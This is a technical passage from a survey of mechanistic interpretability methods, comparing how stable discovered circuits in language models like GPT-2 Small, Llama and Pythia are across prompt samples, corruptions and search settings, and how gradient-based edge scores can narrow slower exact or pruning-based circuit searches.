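The tests described so far evaluate a circuit found in a single search on one set of prompts. Repeating the search with one change shows how much of the circuit depends on what was changed. The researcher keeps the model and task fixed and changes the sample of prompts, their wording, the kind of corruption or a setting of the method. The researcher then measures how closely the new circuit matches the old one.

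Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) give a statistical reason for such checks in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. A circuit is an estimate computed from a sample, so researchers should report its uncertainty. They also point out that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

### Why edge sets agree less than node sets

The usual measure of agreement is again overlap, the share of all the edges (or nodes) in either circuit that both contain. If two circuits have $n$ edges each and $s$ of them differ, the overlap is

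$$J = \frac{n-s}{n+s}$$

Swapping a fifth of the edges lowers the overlap to 0.67, and an overlap of 0.8 means the circuits share 89% of their edges.

Edge sets can differ even when the nodes and the mechanism are the same. Suppose head C depends on a signal that head A computes. C can read it from A directly or from head B, which passes it on. Either route is enough, so a search may keep only one.

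| | Edges in the circuit |
|---|---|
| First run | embedding→A, A→B, **A→C**, B→logits, C→logits |
| Second run | embedding→A, A→B, **B→C**, B→logits, C→logits |

Both circuits contain the same five nodes, so the node overlap is 1. They share four of six edges, so the edge overlap is 0.67.

Nodes also overlap more than edges by chance. Two random selections that each contain a share $p$ of the units overlap by about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.33 for half of the nodes but only 0.005 for 1% of the edges. A circuit with 1% of the edges can easily include half of the nodes, so an edge overlap of 0.6 can be much further above chance than a node overlap of 0.6.

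### Three explanations for disagreement

Low overlap can come from noise in the scores. Each score is an average over a limited number of prompts, and gradient scores also contain approximation error. Using more prompts reduces the sampling error, and exact patching removes the approximation error.

Using a different corruption can also change the circuit found. Replacing a name and adding random noise to the embeddings remove different information, so they measure different effects. Any resulting disagreement between circuits would remain even with unlimited prompts and exact patching.

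Finally, several circuits may work equally well, as in the example with heads A, B and C. To check this, the researcher runs both circuits on the same prompts and sees whether each preserves the behaviour. This transfer test also helps to show whether the model uses different mechanisms for different inputs. If it does, a circuit found on one kind of input should fail on the other.

### Resampling the prompts for edge scores

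Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, scored edges with EAP and EAP-IG. They first compared EAP with exact patching on individual prompts in GPT-2 Small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was typically about half the mean, while the standard deviation of its EAP score often exceeded the mean. The variation in exact effects comes from the prompts alone, so the extra variation in EAP scores comes from the gradient approximation.

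Méloux and colleagues conclude that the signal for a given edge is weak, but their conclusion applies to single prompts. Averaging an edge's score over independent prompts reduces its relative error in proportion to the square root of the number of prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a relative error of about 10%. Repeated searches would then disagree about edges close to the cut-off, but should almost always include an edge with twice the necessary score. Averaging does not correct an estimate that is wrong in the same direction on most prompts.

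They then tested whole circuits from EAP-IG. They drew 100 prompt sets from the original one with replacement, so each set repeated some prompts and left out about a third. They also generated new datasets and, for two of the three tasks, paraphrased the prompts. The average overlap was 0.56 for resampled prompts, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

The table shows some of the individual results. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

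| | Resampled prompts: overlap | Error | New datasets: overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 0.67 | 11% | 0.88 | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.39 | 66% | 0.86 | 15% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 21% | 0.74 | 24% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 80% | 0.80 | 77% |

New datasets gave more stable circuits than resampled ones, which is surprising because resampling is meant to imitate the variation between fresh samples. The two overlaps should be similar if the datasets have the same size. For IOI in Llama, the error also fell from 66% to 15%, which suggests that the two experiments differed in some other way, such as the number of prompts or the size of the circuits. The higher overlap is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism itself is stable across datasets.

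Many of these circuits also fail at the task. A circuit that gives the wrong answer on 80% of prompts does not explain the behaviour, however much it overlaps with circuits from other searches. When circuits are small, changing one edge can also change the overlap substantially. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues list for the instruction-tuned Llama model have between 3 and 33 edges. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.75, below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest as a minimum for calling a circuit stable.

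### Changing the method's settings

In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once for Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, which gave 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and seven appeared in more than 70% of them. The edge from MLP 10 to the logits appeared most often, in 92%. The methods select from a small pool of edges and usually include the same few strong ones, but vary in which others they include. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that overlap counts every edge equally, so it can miss a stable core of edges when the minor ones change.

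They also compared seven configurations on the instruction-tuned Llama model. On Greater-Than, using corrupted activations instead of averages as replacement values gave an overlap of 0.57 between the two circuits. The circuits have 16 and 28 edges, so this overlap is only possible if the larger one contains every edge of the smaller one. On subject-verb agreement, the same change added or removed a single edge.

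Other settings changed which edges were in the circuit. On IOI, EAP-IG found a circuit of six edges when it took the median of each edge's scores. When it summed the scores instead, it found seven edges, only two of which were in the median circuit. The version of EAP-IG that uses only the clean and corrupted prompts found a circuit that shared only one edge with the median circuit.

Most of the configurations had the same error, but that doesn't show that these are alternative circuits that work equally well. A circuit of three edges and one of twelve both failed on 69% of IOI prompts. Their equal failure rate is not evidence that they implement the same mechanism, since both may restore almost nothing.

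### Changing the corruption

To test the effect of the corruption, Méloux and colleagues replaced the matched prompts with clean prompts that had random noise added to their embeddings. On GPT-2 Small, they increased the noise from 0.01 to 5 in nine steps. The selected edges changed with the amount of noise, and the agreement between circuits varied most at a noise level of around 0.2.

This shows that the result depends on the corruption, but not why. Stronger noise tests something different about the model, and it also makes each patch larger, which tends to make gradient estimates less accurate. Repeating the experiment with exact patching would separate these two effects.

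*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Spectral Circuit Analysis (SCA), which finds circuits without corrupted prompts. The nodes it scores are attention heads and the two weight matrices of each MLP block. Unlike attribution patching, SCA uses the gradients of the weights.

1. Write five paraphrases of each of 100 examples, compute the gradient of the task metric for each paraphrase and average the five gradients.
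2. For all the heads in a layer, or for its two MLP matrices, collect the 100 averaged gradients in a table.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of these gradients.
4. Score each node by how much its weights contribute to those directions.

For a node $u$ with $d_u$ weights in group $B$, the score is

$$I(u) = c_B \cdot \frac{\lVert U_B[u] \rVert^2}{d_u}$$

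The columns of $U_B$ are the selected directions, and $U_B[u]$ contains the rows for the weights of $u$. The factor $c_B$ is close to 1 if the gradients for different examples point in nearly the same direction and close to 0 if they cancel. The idea is that directions shared by many examples reflect the task, and that averaging over paraphrases removes effects of the wording.

To compare SCA with EAP, Zhang and colleagues turned EAP's edge scores into node scores by summing the absolute scores of each node's edges. They then corrupted the highest-ranked attention heads in order and measured how quickly the behaviour disappeared. SCA did about as well as the EAP methods on most of twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small. On three of the tasks, however, removing 80% of the effect took 20 to 40 of SCA's top-ranked heads, compared with 5 to 15 of EAP-IG's.

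On IOI, the ten heads ranked highest by SCA were all among the 26 in the circuit found by hand, as were the ten ranked highest by EAP-IG. Over the whole ranking, the EAP methods did better, with an average precision of 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.69 for SCA. In Pythia-160M, SCA did worse on several tasks, and on Greater-Than the test was unreliable, giving erratic results for every method, including a random ranking.

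These comparisons measure how good the rankings are, not whether SCA's rankings change less than EAP's when the prompts change, which would be the main reason to prefer SCA here. The closest evidence is that SCA's average precision on IOI stayed between 0.65 and 0.68 as the number of paraphrases rose from 2 to 15. Méloux and colleagues found that EAP-IG's circuits were already fairly stable under paraphrasing, so wording may not be the largest source of disagreement. SCA's search does not depend on a corrupted prompt, but its ranking depends on the set of paraphrases.

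### Different edges, same behaviour

Low overlap between circuits may matter little if they behave alike. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) argues this from 75 circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The edges were scored mainly with ACDC, which does not use gradients, so gradient error cannot explain the disagreement among the ACDC circuits.

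In their task, the model must continue a sequence of random words that appeared earlier in the prompt. They divided the words into four bands by their frequency in the model's training data, and added a control condition that mixes the bands. For each condition, they ran ACDC on three independently generated datasets. They repeated the analysis with EAP-IG. In the table, accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the circuit predicts the right word out of the whole vocabulary.

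| | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | ACDC accuracy, own band | ACDC accuracy, other bands | EAP-IG accuracy, own band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% | 15% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% | 9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% | 2% |

The overlaps are for ACDC's circuits, and the EAP-IG circuits have the same number of edges as ACDC's. Overlap fell in the larger models, even between circuits from the same band, but the circuits still worked on each other's prompts. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another dataset from its own band, its accuracy was 99% to 102% of the original.

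ACDC selected some edges for only one band. Adding these edges to a core shared by all conditions improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on the band they were selected for. Most of these edges therefore help with the task in general. Only 1% to 2% of these edges appeared in all three runs for their band.

Keeping only the edges selected in every run works poorly. In the largest model, the edges selected in all five conditions recovered just 14% of the circuit's accuracy. If two routes are interchangeable and some runs keep one while others keep the other, keeping only the shared edges removes both. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

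When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of the nodes in the unanimous core, the core's accuracy in the largest model rose from about 12% to 97%. The core had the right nodes but lacked some of the edges between them, a problem that a test that keeps whole nodes would have missed.

In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, but circuits found on more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to circuit size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. The gap did not appear on a subject-verb agreement task, where circuits also differed in their edges but transferred well.

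Two further experiments support the claim that the mechanism is the same. In the first, which does not use the circuits, the researchers replaced the residual stream at the position where the model makes its prediction with the one from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when the donor came from the same band.

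The other experiment checked that the procedure can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorised answer after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules. The overlap was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Circuits for the same rule also transferred almost perfectly, whereas the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

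These results favour the explanation that several circuits work equally well. They can't show whether the full model uses several routes in parallel or whether ACDC can reduce the same computation in several ways. Finding out would require ablating several of the alternative circuits together. The search also used only one kind of corruption, so the study doesn't test how the circuits depend on the kind used.

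The argument also applies only to circuits that work, which excludes most of the Llama circuits in the resampling study. In the band comparison, EAP-IG did badly at ACDC's circuit sizes and needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to reach half of the model's accuracy. Even at those larger sizes, its circuits did at most 4.6 percentage points better on their own band than on the others. They therefore show no sign of separate mechanisms either, but they are much less complete than ACDC's.

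Some differences between prompts may still be real. As Bayat Makou and colleagues note, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* found that IOI prompts with different templates fall into families with systematically different circuits. That study did not test whether the circuits transfer between families.

### Consistent nodes that are not specific to a task

High agreement can also be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG and RelP to score nodes on six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The nodes were whole heads and MLP blocks in one analysis, and single neurons inside the MLP blocks in the other.

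For each of 1,000 examples, they took the top 10% of nodes as that example's circuit. The task circuit is the set of nodes that appear in at least half of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they set the outputs of a task's circuit to zero and recorded the drop in accuracy on that task. They then subtracted the average drop on the same task when they ablated the other tasks' circuits instead.

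| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 89% | 78% | 4% | 5% |
| Specificity, in percentage points | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

When circuits are made of whole components, the same components recur from example to example, but ablating another task's circuit damages performance on a task nearly as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, but few of their neurons recur across examples.

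Component reuse is high partly because the circuits draw mostly on a small set of MLP blocks. The circuit for one example has 23 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components, and EAP-IG's task circuits in the two Gemma models consist almost entirely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits for different examples, and for different tasks, can hardly differ.

The circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Noise may be one reason, but the methods also estimate different interventions, because Li and Subramani computed RelP's coefficients on the corrupted prompt and averaged EAP-IG's gradients over points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

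The lack of specificity persisted when average activations were used instead of zeros, with figures for components of 1.6 points for EAP-IG and 6.9 for RelP. Li and Subramani did not try activations from matched corrupted prompts, which would leave more of the general processing intact. They also did not score edges, and two tasks can use the same MLP blocks through different connections. The nine-task comparison by Hanna and colleagues suggests that this happens, since unrelated tasks shared many nodes but few edges.

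Some components do appear to be task-specific when the scoring keeps MLP blocks from crowding out the heads. SCA does this by dividing each node's score by its number of weights. Zhang and colleagues used it to compare twelve tasks in GPT-2 Small and tested groups of nodes by restricting the residual stream to the directions associated with them. A group of six nodes that SCA had marked as specific to IOI raised the logit difference on IOI by 0.67 and did not raise it on any other task. Another group of nine nodes raised it on all twelve. However, the division between specific and general nodes depends partly on the chosen threshold. Changing the threshold for a general node by 20% relabeled up to 36 of the 168 nodes.

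## Using gradient scores to narrow a slower search

Exact search is slow because it tests every edge, even though most edges don't matter. Researchers can shorten the list by scoring all edges with gradients, then testing only the highest-scoring ones with the slower method. Comparing the two sets of results also shows what kinds of mistakes the gradient scores make.

### EAP followed by ACDC

Syed and colleagues tried this on the Docstring task. They ran EAP, kept the edges that scored above a threshold, and then ran ACDC on that subgraph. They varied the EAP and ACDC thresholds independently and compared the true and false positive rates of the resulting circuits with EAP's ROC curve.

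ACDC only removes edges from the subgraph it starts with, so running it after EAP can lower the true and false positive rates but never raise them. The combination beats EAP alone if its circuit contains more reference edges than an EAP circuit with the same false positive rate. Syed and colleagues found such an improvement, which they show in a plot without summary numbers, and they recommend running EAP first and then ACDC.

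This fits EAP's errors on Docstring, the worst of which are overestimates for edges from the embeddings. An exact test reveals an overestimate immediately. Still, this is weak evidence for the combination in general. Docstring is the one task on which ACDC alone had already beaten EAP, and the 37-edge reference circuit does not reproduce the behaviour. Two thresholds also give many more circuits to choose from than one ranking does.

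### What a filter saves and what it can lose

Limiting an exact search to the 10% of GPT-2 Small's edges with the highest gradient scores reduces it from 32,491 tests to at most 3,249. At the speed measured for ACDC on 200 IOI examples, the search then takes about half an hour instead of more than five hours. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same filter leaves about 159,000 tests and shortens the search from roughly two years to about ten weeks. The number of tests still grows with the square of the number of components.

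The risk is that an edge the filter drops cannot come back. Suppose the true circuit has 300 edges and the filter keeps 285 of them among its 3,249 candidates. The exact search can remove the 2,964 useless candidates, but it can't recover the 15 missing edges. If $R$ is the true circuit, $F$ the set of candidates and $C$ the final circuit, then

$$\frac{|C \cap R|}{|R|} \le \frac{|F \cap R|}{|R|}$$

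because $C$ lies inside $F$. A useless candidate costs one extra test, while a missing edge damages the result permanently. The filter should therefore aim for high recall (the true positive rate) and tolerate many false positives.

Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, measured this ceiling for attention heads. Their filter ranks heads without gradients, using their weights, their activations, and how much the activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. It removes 56% of the heads on average, and path patching then searches the rest. Because path patching tests pairs of heads, keeping 44% of the heads leaves about 19% of the pairs. Measured time savings ranged from 60% to 93%.

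On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the filter kept 90% of the heads that path patching finds without a filter, and the final circuit contained 86% of them. In GPT-2 Large, the filter kept 53%, and the final circuit contained 48%. That circuit restored 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the circuit from the unfiltered search, which was twice as large.

The number of candidates needed depends heavily on the task. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* patched MLP neurons of Gemma 2 9B exactly, starting with the largest gradient estimates, until the average error in a layer fell below 1% of the total effect. This required patching 32 of a layer's 14,336 neurons for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual completion. By this standard, a filter that kept the top 10% would keep more neurons than needed for the first task and too few for the other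 two.

Exact tests of the candidates give little information about the edges or nodes that the filter discarded. In the same study, the researchers used the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates to correct all the others. This made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings. A small sample drawn from the whole range of scores gave a much better correction.

Kramár and colleagues check the discarded nodes by patching them in random subsets. Each run tests many nodes at once, which matters for a model like Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt. If no subset changes the metric much, the discarded nodes are unlikely to include one with a strong effect, unless other nodes cancelled that effect.

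Kramár and colleagues test each candidate node with the rest of the model clean, including the discarded nodes. ACDC run on an EAP subgraph instead holds the discarded edges at their corrupted values. If EAP has dropped one of two redundant edges, ACDC will find the other essential and keep it. If EAP has dropped both, the behaviour is gone before ACDC's first test.

### EAP followed by Edge Pruning

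Edge Pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, learns which edges to keep instead of testing them one at a time. It replaces each edge's on/off switch in the general patching formula with a mask value between 0 and 1, so the receiver's input is a mixture of the source's clean and corrupted outputs. Training adjusts only the masks, not the model's weights, to reduce the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. Noise during training drives most masks to 0 or 1, and the rest are rounded using a cut-off such as 0.5.

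Bhaskar and colleagues first used only edge masks, but found it hard to remove enough edges during training. They then added a mask for each source node that can switch off all the node's outgoing edges at once. So even this edge-level method relies on node-level decisions to find small circuits.

On 200 IOI examples, circuits with about 3.4% of the edges had a KL divergence from the full model of 0.25 for Edge Pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning, to combine speed with quality.

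Gu, Nair and colleagues tested that idea on IOI in GPT-2 Small in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025). They used EAP to discard low-scoring edges, then used the remaining scores to set the starting values of Edge Pruning's masks. They set the EAP threshold very low to protect edges that matter only in combination, but they don't report what share of edges it removed. All the final circuits leave out about 94% of the edges. They measured accuracy against the hand-found circuit.

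| | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.698 | 3.13 | not given | 4 s |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 49 min |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 26 min |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and found a circuit of nearly the same quality. The reason for the speedup is unclear. Edge Pruning handles all the masks for a receiver in one operation, so having fewer candidates should not make a training step much faster. Better starting values might let training finish in fewer steps, but Gu and colleagues did not test the filter and the starting values separately.

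The hybrid circuit contains all four S-Inhibition Heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10), which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. EAP alone did not keep all four at this circuit size. Gu and colleagues explain that these heads work together, so each one gets a low score. In the data that Syed and colleagues published, scores for edges from S-Inhibition Heads vary about five times as much as scores for edges outside the circuit. These edges are weaker than Name Mover edges, but a low threshold should still keep many of them.

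The corrupted prompts could be another explanation for the low scores. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the names but kept the template, so the repeated name stayed in the same position. The S-Inhibition Heads mainly pass on that position, so changing only the names should have little effect through them. If Gu and colleagues corrupted their prompts the same way, low scores for these heads would be correct for that corruption.

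### Starting values instead of a filter

A researcher can also use gradient scores without deleting any edges beforehand. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, gave every edge a mask in Edge Pruning and used EAP-IG scores only to set the masks' starting values. They ranked the edges in each layer by absolute score and converted the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge. Training for 1,000 steps could then raise the mask of an edge that EAP-IG had undervalued.

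On the private test set of the MIB benchmark, this raised the average CPR from 1.59 for EAP-IG to 1.75. Almost all of the gain came from IOI in GPT-2 Small, where the CPR rose from 1.89 to 2.37. The two results for Qwen 2.5 changed by 0.02 or less. The average CMD worsened slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04. Averaging these scores with those of three EAP variants gave a CPR of 1.83 and a CMD of 0.03.

Mondorf and colleagues compared their method with EAP-IG but not with Edge Pruning run from ordinary starting values. Their results therefore show what the slower stage added on one task, but not how much the gradient scores helped that stage.

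### A trained agent on a filtered graph

*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) reports the most detailed evidence on what a gradient filter leaves out. Its slower search uses an agent trained by reinforcement learning to remove edges from GPT-2 Small. EAP-IG first selects the top 3,000 edges, about 9% of the graph. At each step the agent removes 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, removes all remaining edges from one component, or stops. Removals are permanent, and one model run measures the effect of each step.

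The reward favours small circuits but carries a heavy penalty if faithfulness falls below a target. Khadka defines faithfulness as

$$f = 1 - \frac{D(C)}{D(\varnothing)}$$

where $D(C)$ is the KL divergence between the full model and the circuit, and $D(\varnothing)$ is the divergence with every edge corrupted. One agent trained on twelve variants of IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring. Khadka then applied it to seven other behaviours, with twenty prompt pairs for each behaviour.

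Before the agent starts, Khadka measures the faithfulness of the whole candidate set, which shows how much the filter has lost. Faithfulness was 0.93 to 0.99 for IOI, 0.85 to 0.92 for Docstring and 0.92 to 1.00 for the seven other behaviours. For induction, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, the candidate set contained a faithful circuit only when it had about 16,000 edges. Khadka left induction out because the agent cannot search that many. An exact search would also still need half its tests if the filter kept half the graph.

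The table compares circuit sizes for six behaviours at a faithfulness of about 0.9 or higher. The EAP-IG circuits come from a greedy search over EAP-IG scores, with the logit or probability difference as the metric.

| | ACDC, edges | ACDC, passes | EAP-IG, edges | Agent, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 84 | 4,383 | 100 | 464 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 4,155 | 100 | 390 |
| IOI | 211 | 11,918 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
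| Docstring | 502 | 19,940 | 2,000 | 725 |
| Multiple choice | 217 | 9,599 | 2,000 | 700 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | 7,682 | over 3,000 | 290 |

On Greater-Than and gendered pronouns, the gradient ranking gives circuits almost as compact as those from ACDC's exact search. On multiple choice, it needs nine times as many edges as ACDC. The top 3,000 edges preserve most of the behaviour on these tasks, so they contain a working circuit, along with many edges that the model doesn't need. A slower search can remove the extra edges. On induction, however, the necessary edges rank too low to reach the slower search, so it can't recover them.

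The agent's choices support this reading. Between 30% and 50% of the edges in its circuits rank too low to appear in a circuit of the same size chosen by score alone, yet its circuits were at least as faithful as those score-only circuits on nine of ten behaviours. Deleting the low-ranked edges also lowered faithfulness on nine of ten behaviours, but this is weaker evidence because deleting a third of any working circuit would usually do that.

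Exact search also had failures. On the task of naming a country's capital, ACDC did not exceed a faithfulness of 0.72 at any threshold Khadka tried, while the agent reached 0.89 with 650 edges.

Khadka acknowledges that the agent doesn't find the smallest circuits or use the least compute. It uses about 2,500 passes per behaviour, after roughly 600,000 for training. Adapting it to a new behaviour, which produced the smaller circuits in the table, takes another 40,000. Running ACDC on the same 3,000 candidates would be a natural comparison and would take at most 3,000 passes per threshold, but Khadka ran it on the full graph.

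### Flagging unreliable scores

A filter that keeps high scores cannot rescue a component whose score is wrongly low. The routine that Zhang and Wang call Screen–Flag–Fix selects components by how unreliable their scores are instead:

1. Estimate the effect of every attention head by attribution patching.
2. Flag each head whose reliability score exceeds a threshold, which means that the curvature term is large relative to the estimate.
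3. Add the second-order correction to the flagged estimates and leave the others unchanged.

Every head stays in the ranking. Attribution patching ranks head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small only 27th on IOI, but the head's reliability score was 1.32, above the suggested threshold of 0.3, so the routine flagged it for correction. A filter that kept only the top 20 heads would have dropped it.

With a threshold of 0.1, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. That 28% almost certainly excludes the flagging, because the reliability score needs the same computation as the single-step correction. The savings are clearer with the five-step correction. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for a single step and ten for five steps. If the routine flags 40% of the heads, the average is $2 + 0.4 \times 10 = 6$ passes per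 head instead of 10.

Flagging can work even when the correction does not. In the earlier example of a saturated attention weight, the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02, while the true drop is 0.88. The reliability score for that step alone is about 4, so the routine would flag it, but a single second-order correction raises the predicted drop to just 0.10. Patching the flagged components exactly would fix such cases, but it requires one forward pass per component.

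### Searching nodes at several levels

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reduces the search by considering nodes instead of edges, and uses no gradient filter. It learns masks for attention blocks, MLP blocks, heads and single neurons in one training run. Each mask mixes a node's clean and corrupted outputs, as in Edge Pruning, and each level has its own penalty for nodes that stay in the circuit. If a block's mask is off, everything inside the block is off too.

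They argue that edge methods are too coarse because they keep or remove the whole output of a component. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for gendered pronouns and Greater-Than contain only 3 and 5 of the 12 MLP blocks, with 4% and 12% of all hidden MLP neurons. The IOI circuit keeps all 12 blocks and, by the layer-by-layer figures, 24,564 of the 36,864 hidden neurons. (The summary table lists 12,300 as active, which is actually the number removed.)

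The comparison with edge methods counts attention heads, at roughly equal shares of removed edges.

| | Heads | KL divergence | Logit or probability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, EAP | 116 | 2.447 | −0.181 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 41 | 0.360 | 3.210 |
| IOI, node pruning | 21 | 0.600 | 3.203 |
| Gendered pronoun, EAP | 106 | 0.148 | 2.564 |
| Gendered pronoun, node pruning | 37 | 0.490 | 2.615 |
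| Greater-Than, EAP | 113 | 0.086 | 0.374 |
| Greater-Than, Edge Pruning | 74 | 0.039 | 0.389 |
| Greater-Than, node pruning | 28 | 0.006 | 0.391 |

Node pruning always keeps the fewest heads, but it is the most faithful method only on Greater-Than. Counting heads also favours node pruning, since an edge circuit includes a head even if it keeps just one of that head's connections.

Haider and colleagues report 6.3 GB of memory for node pruning, 33 GB for Edge Pruning and 73 GB for EAP. Node pruning needs less because it doesn't have to separate the terms of the residual stream. EAP's 73 GB probably reflects the software or the batch size, since with 32 prompts of 64 tokens, the stored outputs of all sources in GPT-2 Small take up about 1 GB and the gradients of all receivers about 3 GB.

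The IOI circuit keeps heads only in layers 0, 9, 10 and 11, so it contains none of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Its logit difference is still 3.20, compared with 3.18 for the full model. The corrupted prompts are again a likely reason. They are IOI prompts with different names, and if the repeated name stays in the same position, the S-Inhibition Heads can take their corrupted values and still pass on the right position. A circuit search could then drop these heads with little effect on the logit difference.

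Haider and colleagues acknowledge that their masks do not show which nodes exchange information, and suggest combining node and edge pruning. Under the counting rule used for GPT-2 Small, the 21 heads, 12 MLP blocks, embedding and logits of the IOI circuit have 1,028 edges between them. An exact edge search within the circuit would need about a thirtieth as many tests as a search of the full graph. But the search could not find the connections from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers, because the node stage has already removed those heads.
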